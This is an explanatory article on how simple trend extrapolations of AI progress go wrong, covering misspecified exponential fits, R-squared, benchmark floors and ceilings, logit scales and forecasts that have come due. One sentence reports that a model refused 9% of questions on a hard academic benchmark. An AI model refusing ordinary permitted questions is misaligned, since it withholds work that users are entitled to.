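# Errors in extrapolating AI trends with simple models

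## What a trend extrapolation is and how it can go wrong

Trend extrapolation is a way to forecast a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending that curve into the future. In artificial intelligence (AI), the curve is usually a straight line on a log scale, fitted to a series such as test scores or computing power and extended for some years. The calculation takes minutes, and simple methods like this have a good record in several other fields. They also go wrong in ways that follow from the method itself, so someone who knows how a forecaster drew the line can often tell whether the forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

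### The line and its doubling time

A log scale is an axis on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, makes a straight line on such an axis. If y is the quantity, t is time and log is the natural logarithm, the line is

log y = a + bt

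Here a is the height of the line at time zero and b is its slope. Undoing the logarithm gives y = e^a · e^(bt), which doubles whenever bt rises by ln 2, or about 0.693, so the doubling time is ln 2 / b. For instance, a slope of 0.099 per month gives a doubling time of seven months. A single doubling time describes the whole series only if growth is exponential. If the growth rate changes, the doubling time does too, and a single figure is an average over the period the forecaster chose to fit.

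Most AI forecasts of this kind start from one of four series.

*Benchmark scores* are results on a fixed set of test questions, usually the percentage a model answers correctly. The best scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues.

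An AI's *task length*, or time horizon, is the amount of human working time needed for tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and estimates it from AI success rates on tasks with known human completion times.

*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling about every five or six months.

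*Price* is what a user pays for a fixed amount of AI output, or for output of a fixed quality. It has been falling, so b is negative and forecasters quote a halving time.

### Inside the data and beyond it

Extrapolation means estimating a value outside the range of the data, while interpolation means estimating one within it. Suppose a forecaster has measured the length of tasks that AI models released from 2019 to 2025 can complete. Almost any smooth curve that passes near the points will give about the same estimate for the middle of 2022, because there are measurements on both sides. For 2028 there are measurements on only one side, so the estimate depends on the type of curve the forecaster assumes.

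Two curves can be nearly indistinguishable over the range of the data and diverge soon afterwards. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, looks like an exponential in its early part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting one, because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) did fit an S-shaped model to the task-length data, and it implied a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential kept climbing. The S-shaped model fitted the past data better, but it also had more parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous.

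A model is misspecified when its assumed form (the curve, the noise or both) differs from that of the process that produced the data. Draper (1995) separated a model's structure from its parameters, the numbers that have meaning only once someone has chosen the structure. In the straight-line model, the structure is "log y is linear in t, plus random scatter", and the parameters are a and b. Draper observed that statisticians commonly report uncertainty about the parameters but less commonly about the structure. *Consistent nonlinear dynamics* distinguishes more sharply between a parametric error, which is a wrong value for a number in the model, and a structural error, which means that no model in the class could have generated the data, so better parameter values cannot fix it.

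Almost any two-parameter model of AI progress is misspecified in the strict sense. A forecaster cares about how much error this causes at the date being forecast.

### Three parts of forecast error

A forecast can miss because of random noise, badly estimated parameters, or a curve with the wrong form. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* makes the same distinction for quantities such as a pension fund's future surplus.

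For a straight line the first two parts have an exact expression. Suppose the line is the right form, the forecaster fits it by least squares (choosing the a and b that make the sum of squared gaps between line and points as small as possible), and the n points scatter around it independently with variance σ². The expected squared error of a forecast for time t is then

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

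where the tᵢ are the dates of the points and t̄ is their average. The 1 is noise in the future value itself, and no amount of data removes it. The other two terms are parameter error: 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term from uncertainty about its slope. The slope term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, which is why error bands fan out. Both parameter terms shrink towards zero as points accumulate.

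If the form is wrong, the error also includes the gap between the true curve and the line that the fit settles on, and more data points do not shrink that gap. In a made-up series, a quantity doubles six times in four years while its growth speeds up, with 6 × (t/4)² doublings after t years. A least-squares line through many evenly spaced points settles on 6 × (t/4) − 1 doublings. Within the four years, this line is never off by more than one doubling, a factor of two, which ordinary scatter could easily hide. Two years after the data end, the line gives 8 doublings but the true figure is 13.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 45.

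Ten times as many measurements from the same four years would not correct the forecast. It would still be 8 doublings, but with a narrower error band, so the forecaster would be more confident in a wrong number. Other kinds of data could help, such as measurements from later dates or evidence about what drives the growth.

Forecasters in other fields see the effect in practice. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explained that such intervals (ranges that should contain a future value with a stated probability) tend to be too narrow, because forecasts usually do worse on new data than the fit to old data would suggest. The statistician Rob Hyndman wrote in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) that, for one common family of time-series models, nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 71% to 87% of the time. Hyndman counts four sources of error rather than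 three, because he splits the last one into choosing the wrong model for the past and a later change in the process itself. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, likewise lists changes in the economy during the forecast period separately from a badly specified model. Both errors have the same effect on someone who simply continues a line, because the curve that held for the data doesn't hold afterwards.

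### Seven months or four

Suppose the best AI today completes one-hour tasks half the time. If the length of task that the best AI completes half the time doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times in 24 months and reach about 11 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double six times and reach 64 hours. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about six after two years and about 35 after four.

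Both figures are rounded and come from the same set of measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and about 131 days when the fit starts in 2023. Over 24 months, one hour grows to about 13 hours at the first rate and 48 hours at the second. METR's earlier version of the task set gave almost the same central figure for the whole series, with an interval from 162 to 223 days. That interval implies about 10 to 23 hours after 24 months, well short of 48. It accounts for uncertainty about the slope of a single straight line, but not for the possibility that growth sped up after 2022, in which case a single line is the wrong form.

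The choice of trend greatly changes the forecast date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues expected AI agents to carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, and perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent pace persisted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The faster trend proved more accurate, and the near plateau implied by the S-shaped model has not arrived.

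METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

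### Who relies on these lines

Such forecasts reach many people besides forecasters. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip. They add that investors presumably draw on the chart, and that it helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Academic work also builds on it. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates a doubling time of about seven months to 2030. Over five years, a doubling time of four months instead of seven would make the forecast 86 times as high.

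Trend extrapolation is appealing because it needs only dates and values, and it predicts a value for a specific date, so anyone can check the prediction when that date arrives. Other forecasting methods have problems too. Sarma and colleagues note that models estimating how much computing power would match a human brain depend on inputs that vary by orders of magnitude. In one survey of AI researchers, two ways of describing human-level AI produced median forecasts for its arrival that were 69 years apart.

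There is also no agreed theory of AI progress from which to derive the right curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the task lengths on its chart, so the exponential is "entirely empirical", meaning that the points happen to fall near a line. Some theories have been proposed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model of AI research to derive that task length must grow in proportion to computing power. But the model excludes by assumption the case where AI speeds up its own development through better software alone, which many forecasters consider a real possibility.

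### Saturation, regression to the mean and trend breaks

Three kinds of failure recur when people extrapolate AI trends. The first is *saturation*, in which a measure flattens as it nears its ceiling, whether or not the underlying ability has stopped growing. MMLU scores rose by about 10 points a year between 2020 and 2024, and a straight line through the scores for those two years passes 100% in 2025. Task length has no maximum, but a test with a finite set of tasks can only measure up to a certain length. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

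*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one, or to reflect a less extreme true value. If ten models have exactly equal ability and each score includes some luck, one will come top, and it will probably do worse on a second test. Forecasters often fit their line only through record-holders, whose scores are likely to be somewhat too high. This misspecifies the noise, because the fit assumes that errors average out to zero, while points selected for being high tend to have positive errors. The problem is worst where measurements are least precise. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 took the record in February 2026 with a task length of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

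A *trend break* is a point at which the rate or level of a trend changes. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since its growth depends on spending that may not keep rising at the same rate. Using OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend line implies. A trend can also speed up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many tests into one index of capability and extends its trend to 2028. It also checks this method and finds that the same forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

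## What happens when a wrong model is fitted

When the fitted curve has the wrong form, it has no true parameter values, but the fitting software still returns estimates, which often look precise. Statisticians know in general terms what these estimates represent, and this explains how a line can run close to every point in a series and then miss the next few badly.

### The closest member of the family

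A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters. The usual method of fitting is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the distribution that makes the observed data most probable. If the scatter around a line follows a bell curve of constant width, this gives the same line as least squares.

When the assumed family of models does not contain the process that produced the data, the maximum likelihood estimate still approaches a definite value as the data grow. White (1982) showed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a handout for statistics students, describes this value as the best approximation to the truth that the assumed model allows.

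"Best" here means having the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. If g is the true distribution of an observation y, and f_θ is the model's distribution when its parameters are θ, the divergence is

D(g, f_θ) = E[log g(y) − log f_θ(y)]

where E is the average over the values of y that the true process produces. It measures how much more probable, on a log scale, the truth makes a typical observation than the model does. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model treats it as fair. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 per toss. Over 100 tosses that adds up to about 2, so the true distribution typically makes the whole sequence about e² (some seven times) more probable than the fair-coin model does.

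Maximum likelihood can minimise the divergence even when g is unknown. It maximises the average of log f_θ(y) over the observations, which approaches E[log f_θ(y)] as the number of independent observations grows. The other term in the divergence, E[log g(y)], is the same for every θ, so the θ that maximises E[log f_θ(y)] also minimises the divergence. Statisticians call this θ the *pseudo-true value*. For a straight line on a log scale, the pseudo-true slope is well defined and can be estimated more precisely with more data, even if the quantity never grew steadily at that rate.

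Observations in a time series are rarely independent, so the guarantee is weaker for them. White later wrote a book extending the theory to such data. In a review of the book, Shalizi notes that some kinds of misspecification prevent convergence even to the best approximation.

### Closest over which dates

For a line with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation σ, the divergence at date t is (μ(t) − a − bt)² / (2σ²), where μ(t) is the true average of log y at that date. The fit minimises the average divergence over the dates in the sample. Dates outside the sample don't affect this average, so the line could be wrong by any amount in 2030 without making the fit worse.

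The pseudo-true slope therefore depends on which dates the forecaster includes. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for linear models in general, the best-fitting slope changes with the range of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is curved. When it is curved, two studies that fit the same model to the same process can report different slopes because they cover different ranges. The paper also points out that a wrong model will usually look right over a narrow enough range.

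METR's two doubling times for AI task length, a longer one since 2019 and a shorter one since 2023, could be an example of this. If growth has been speeding up gradually, each figure is a good estimate of the best straight line for its own period, but neither is the "true" doubling time. A trend break around 2023 could also produce these two numbers.

*Covariate shift* occurs when the inputs for which predictions are needed differ from the inputs in the data, while the relationship between input and output stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that the best remedy for a misspecified model, when there are plenty of data, is to weight the observations. Each observation's weight is how common its input is among the cases of interest, divided by how common it is in the data. For example, if women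 are half of a population but a third of a survey sample, each woman's answer counts 1.5 times. If the model is correct, equal weights are best.

Forecasting is the most extreme form of covariate shift. The input is the date, and every date of interest lies in the future, so weighting the data to match those dates would give every observed point a weight of zero. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on S-shaped curves, similarly notes that a forecaster's dataset is incomplete and that the missing part is not a random sample of the whole. Instead of weighting this way, forecasters usually drop old points or give them less weight, assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past more than the distant past.

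### An exponential fitted to a logistic curve

A small example without any noise shows how large the error can be. Suppose a quantity follows the logistic curve

y = 100 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t is in years. The ceiling is 100, the growth rate is 1 a year, and the curve reaches its midpoint of 50 at year 0. It starts out growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year. A forecaster at year −1 has six yearly values, from year −6 to year −1, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The fitted line is

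ln y = 4.325 + 0.944t

| Year | True value | Fitted exponential | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| −3 | 4.74 | 4.44 | 0.94 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 75.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 194 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 500 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 1,284 | 13.5 |

Over the period covered by the data, the exponential is never more than about 9% off. R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is 0.999 out of a possible 1. One year past the data, the forecast is 51% too high, and by year 3 it is 13 times the ceiling.

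The forecast depends on the choice of dates in this example too. An exponential fitted only to years −6 to −4 has a growth rate of 0.99 and forecasts about 1,870 for year 3. One fitted to years −3 to −1 has a growth rate of 0.87 and forecasts about 880. Using the more recent years cuts the forecast by more than half, but it is still about nine times too high.

The standard 95% prediction intervals miss the true values for both year 3 and year 0. If the forecaster treats the small gaps between the points and the line as random noise and applies the prediction-interval formula for a straight line, the interval for year 3 runs from about 900 to 1,840. The interval for year 0 runs from 58 to 98, but the true value is 50.

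### What robust standard errors repair

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if someone could collect the data again many times. The ordinary formula assumes that the model is right. White's paper showed how to do without that assumption, with what statisticians call the *sandwich estimator* or *robust standard errors*. For the slope of a line, the ordinary squared standard error is

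s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s² is a single estimate of the scatter for all points. The simplest sandwich version is

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²rᵢ² / [Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]²

where rᵢ is the gap between point i and the line. Each point contributes its own gap, so it does not matter if the gaps are larger at some dates, or if some of them come from curvature.

Ordinary and sandwich standard errors can differ a lot. Buja and colleagues relate the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts to local demographics and building use. The coefficient on the percentage of industrial property has an ordinary standard error of 0.32 and a sandwich standard error of 0.59. The association with homelessness looks clear under the ordinary standard error but could easily be chance under the sandwich one.

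But the sandwich estimator measures uncertainty about the fitted line. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2011) explain in *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates* that robust errors in a regression are valid for the slope of the line that comes closest on average to the true curve, over the population that the data came from. In the logistic example, the ordinary standard error of the growth rate is 0.016 and the sandwich version is 0.015. (The sandwich figure is only a rough guide to scale, because the formula is justified for large samples and there are six points here.) Both are small because the growth rate of the best exponential for those six years is well determined, and neither contains any information about the ceiling.

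*On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) adds that if a model is nearly correct, its ordinary standard errors are too, so robust ones are unlikely to help much. If the two kinds differ greatly, King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, consider it very optimistic to assume that the wrong model has distorted only the standard errors. They argue that analysts should treat a large difference as a warning about the model. White's paper includes formal tests for misspecification, which compare two ways of calculating how much information the data hold. The two results should agree when the model is correct. These tests can only use the dates in the data, so a curve that bends later can pass them.

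### Why R-squared is nearly always high

R-squared is the share of a series' variation that the fitted curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between points and curve) / (sum of squared gaps between points and their average)

In a series with a strong trend, the second sum is very large, because the early points are far below the average and the late ones far above it. In the logistic example, the values rise 109-fold in five years. In natural logs, the squared gaps add up to 15.6 from the average and 0.019 from the line, so any line that rises at roughly the right speed will have an R-squared above 0.99. Even the accelerating series in the previous section, where the straight line's forecast was too low by a factor of 45, gives an R-squared of about 0.94.

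A straight line can appear to fit a series that has no real trend. In a *random walk*, each value is the previous value plus a random step, with no tendency to go up or down. A straight line fitted against time to a long random walk has an R-squared of about 0.44 on average, although the line doesn't help predict the next step.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated two unrelated random walks of 50 steps, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about five of the 100 cases, but it found one in about 75. With five unrelated series as explanations, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the average R-squared, corrected for the number of explanatory series, was 0.59. When they used the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels, the test gave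 false positives 2% to 10% of the time and the average R-squared was close to zero.

Granger and Newbold also cite a study by Sheppard, who regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money supply and on government and other autonomous spending. The corrected R-squared was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used changes. Granger and Newbold advised building models of both and comparing them.

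For a trend in time, the changes are the growth from one year to the next. In the logistic example, the yearly growth factors are 2.71, 2.69, 2.64, 2.51 and 2.26. They fall faster each year, which a forecaster would not guess from an R-squared of 0.999. Measurement error in real data would hide much of this. If each measurement were typically off by 20%, the growth factors would be off by nearly 30%, more than the whole decline from 2.71 to 2.26.

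### Choosing between growth curves by fit

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested whether a forecaster can avoid the wrong form by fitting several curves and keeping the one that fits best. They collected 29 curves for the spread of new technologies from the literature and sorted them into three classes according to when growth starts to slow. They then simulated datasets from known processes and checked whether they could identify each process from the data. Narrowing the choice to a class was easier than finding the best curve. They concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification", and went on to combine the forecasts of several curves.

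The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the simulated data came from known growth processes, whereas a real process may not match any curve on the list. Sandberg and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a quantity grows exactly exponentially until it is halfway to its ceiling. Earlier data, however plentiful and precise, are then compatible with any higher ceiling. With AI task lengths, too, the S-shaped model fit the data better, but METR's exponential gave the better forecast.

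### When a wrong model forecasts well

Simple curves can still be useful for short-range forecasts. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, calls extrapolation methods reliable, objective and inexpensive, and notes that businesses use them widely for planning up to two years ahead. Over a short enough distance, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so fitting the wrong form causes little error.

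A simple wrong curve can forecast better than the correct one. Suppose the true trend on a log scale bends slightly, so that log y = a + bt + ct² plus independent random scatter. Fitting a straight line causes a systematic error because it leaves out c. Fitting the bend requires estimating c from noisy points, and the forecast error from a mistake in c grows with distance at the same rate as the error from leaving it out. The straight line therefore has the smaller expected squared error at every future date if the true c is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. Both forecasts still get worse with distance.

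The threshold can be high. With six yearly points and scatter of about 30%, the standard error of c is about 0.05. Growth could slow from a factor of 3.3 a year to a factor of 2 over those five years, and a straight line would still forecast about as well as the correct curve. With 21 quarterly points over the same period and equally large independent scatter, the standard error falls by about a third, so a smaller bend is worth fitting.

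Research on the spread of new products fits this result. Meade and Islam (2001) reviewed the literature in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* and concluded that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that no single model is best for every process. They also found that short-term forecasts are a good indication of whether a model is appropriate.

The logistic example has no noise, so the correct curve would forecast it perfectly, but the example shows how long the wrong curve, an exponential, remains useful. A natural benchmark is a forecast of no change, which Granger and Newbold note is often adequate for economic series. Made at year −1, the no-change forecast is 26.9 for every later year. For year 0, the exponential is better, with an error of a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the no-change forecast. For year 1, both are wrong by a factor of about 2.7.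 By year 3, the exponential is wrong by a factor of 13.5 and the no-change forecast by 3.5.

The example also supports Meade and Islam's advice about short-term forecasts. Suppose that each year from year −4, the forecaster fits an exponential to all the data so far and forecasts one year ahead. The forecasts for years −3 to 0 are too high by 2%, 7%, 20% and 51%. With measurement errors of 20%, the first two misses would look like chance, and the third might too. A forecaster who recorded the misses would have reason to suspect the exponential by year 0, when the quantity had already reached half its ceiling.

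## Choosing the measure: test scores with a floor and a ceiling

The measure a forecaster chooses can determine much of the shape of the curve they fit to it. Percentage test scores are the clearest example because they have a floor and a ceiling.

### Why scores follow an S-shape

Suppose a model's ability is a number, every question has a difficulty on the same scale, and the model correctly answers all the questions whose difficulty is below its ability and no others. If ability rises steadily, the shape of the score curve depends only on how the difficulties are spread. If they are evenly spread, the score rises in a straight line. If most questions are of medium difficulty and few are very easy or very hard, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

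For example, suppose the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and ability starts two units below the average question and rises by one unit a year. The yearly scores are 2.3%, 15.9%, 50%, 84.1% and 97.7%. Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score gain rises from 14 points a year to 34 and then falls back to 14. A test made of one cluster of easy questions and one of hard questions would give two S-shapes with a flat stretch between them, which a forecaster could mistake for a slowdown in AI.

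### The floor

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score a model gets by guessing. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. A model that can answer a share k of the questions without guessing, and guesses the rest, scores k + (1 − k)/4. The best score in 2020, 44%, therefore corresponds to answering about 25% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 86% corresponds to about 81%.

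On tasks without answer options the floor is zero, and a model scores zero whether it is far from succeeding or just short. How long scores stay at zero depends partly on the scoring rule. The research institute Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models averaged 65% on a detailed rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A rubric gives credit for partial success, so scores can rise long before any model meets that standard.

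### Ceilings below 100%

If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real software problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites analyses that found 5% to 10% of these problems faulty, and reports that 87% of them had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run. Such faults are common. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced Epoch AI's latest reviews of AI tests: one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

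Refusals can also lower the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. If a tester counts refusals as failures, the model can score at most 91%.

Training on the test raises a model's score without raising its ability. The model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have trained it heavily on similar ones. The test's makers can guard against the first problem by keeping the questions private. If a model scores above the ceiling that faulty questions impose, it has probably learned some of the wrong answers in the answer key.

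Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one made of questions that current models fail, so low scores on a new test are partly a design choice. For example, the best model initially scored 12% on the test introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Switching tests also hides saturation in long series. In the bell-curve example, a model two units above the average question scores 97.7%. On a second test whose average question is three units harder, the same model scores 15.9%. A forecaster who switches to the second test at that point and joins the two series drops the flat top of the first S-shape. The joined line keeps climbing, although its later points measure success on different questions. Composite indices, which merge many tests into one number, are meant to put such tests on a common scale.

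### The logit transform

One way to allow for a floor and a ceiling is to fit the line to the *logit* of the score:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, and p / (1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to about 92%. To turn a logit x back into a score, the forecaster calculates 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

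The table applies both scales to the bell-curve example. Each forecast repeats the previous year's gain.

| Year | Actual score | Forecast on the percentage scale | Forecast on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | | |
| 1 | 15.9% | | |
| 2 | 50.0% | 29.5% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 118.3% | 96.6% |

The percentage scale gives a forecast that is much too low for year 2 and impossible for year 4. An exponential would do worse, giving 111% for year 2. The logit forecast for year 2 is about 10 points too high, because the logit is exactly proportional to ability only if the difficulties follow a distribution slightly different from a bell curve.

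The logit is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and near either end a few more or fewer correct answers change it a lot. The ordinary formula is also only right for a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is c, the right formula for a score p is log(p / (c − p)). The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 80.9% between the start of a forecasting survey and the end of 2025. Repeating that gain gives 94% on the ordinary logit scale and 88% on a scale with a 90% ceiling. A straight line on the logit scale also means logistic growth over time, an assumption that has its own problems.

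### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The researchers published only 10 of the projects, to prevent training on the test.

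In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 38.8 points in about 13 months. Repeating that gain gives 80% after another 13 months and an impossible 119% after 26. Repeating the gain on a log scale gives 682% after 13 months. On the logit scale, the score rose from −3.66 to −0.35, and repeating that gain gives about 95% after 13 months.

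Any curve with two parameters can be fitted exactly to two points, so these figures show the effect of the scale and are not forecasts. The starting point is also uncertain, since 2.5% of 240 is six projects. If the agent had completed four or eight, the logit calculation would give 97% or 93%, while the percentage scale would still give about 80%. The logit scale puts much more weight on a few successes near the floor.

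The test conditions also changed between the two dates. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) lists intermediate best scores of 4.17% and then 15.8%. The testers allowed the later models up to 24 hours per project, gave them more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. They say these changes improve results, so some of the rise reflects a better test set-up, and a forecaster cannot assume that the set-up will improve as much again.

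Changing the grader would have distorted the trend more. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human verdicts on earlier models, which averaged 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge gave scores of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human evaluators gave 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the progress.

The projects also show that a question's difficulty for AI can differ from its difficulty for people. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken the freelancer longer, so a forecaster cannot infer the spread of difficulties for AI from human working times.

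### Benchmark forecasts that have come due

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four tests on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for a $5,000 prize pool per question. They could use any method, including trend extrapolation. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, published the first results:

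| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. A different scale would not have fixed this, because even on the logit scale, MATH rose from its starting score of 6.9% almost four times as far as forecast. Progress on the altered images was slower than expected, so the forecasts were not all too low.

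The MATH result depended on a single paper, which came out on the day the question closed and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. No smooth curve through the earlier scores could have predicted that jump. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Steinhardt commissioned a separate forecast from the group Samotsvety without that limit, but the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its distribution for 2026.

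Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that forecasts for the following year were better. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. Forecasts from Steinhardt and the platform Metaculus gave reasonable probability to the outcomes on both MATH and MMLU, but Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU.

A larger study had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters with strong track records for predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the skilled forecasters had given the eventual MATH and MMLU results probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%, while experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. Across all 38 questions that had come due, individual participants did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend.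 This favours simple extrapolation, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities outside AI.

Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI scored a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. The two large underestimates were on tests that had started at 25% and 35%, and the overestimate was on the test that had started highest. A straight line on the percentage scale produces this pattern, but four tests are too few to establish it.

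Early evidence again suggests that some forecasts for 2026 were too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks AI can complete, a measure with no built-in ceiling, already seemed clearly too conservative.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly understates progress on tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil points to a 2016 list of what AI could and could not do, which left out question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, all important by 2025. Erdil also notes that there were no good tests of remote work, and that the AI systems of the time would have done very poorly on one, so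 a straight-line extrapolation might have put success decades or centuries away.

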